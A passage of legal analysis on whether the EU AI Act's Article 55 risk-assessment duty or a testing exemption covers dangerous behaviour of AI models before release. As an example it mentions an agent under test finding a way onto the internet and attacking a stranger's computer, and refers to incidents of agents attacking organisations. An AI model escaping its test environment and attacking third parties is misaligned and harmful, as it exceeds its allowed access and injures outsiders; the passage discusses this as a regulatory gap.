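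The two provisions are hard to reconcile. A developer's duty to assess risks may begin when a model goes on the market and then extend to further work on that model. If so, the outcome could depend on whether the models in the incidents were already on the market. Alternatively, the exemption may cover all testing before release, however dangerous. Article 55's reference to development would then have little effect for a new model, even though its developer may know least about its behaviour at that stage.

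If the Commission's view prevails, a developer's risk register will have to cover what a model might do during the developer's own tests, such as an agent finding a way onto the internet and attacking a stranger's computer. If the exemption applies, the AI Act will not require developers to record this risk, and the organisations that the agents attacked will have to rely on other laws, such as those against computer crime.
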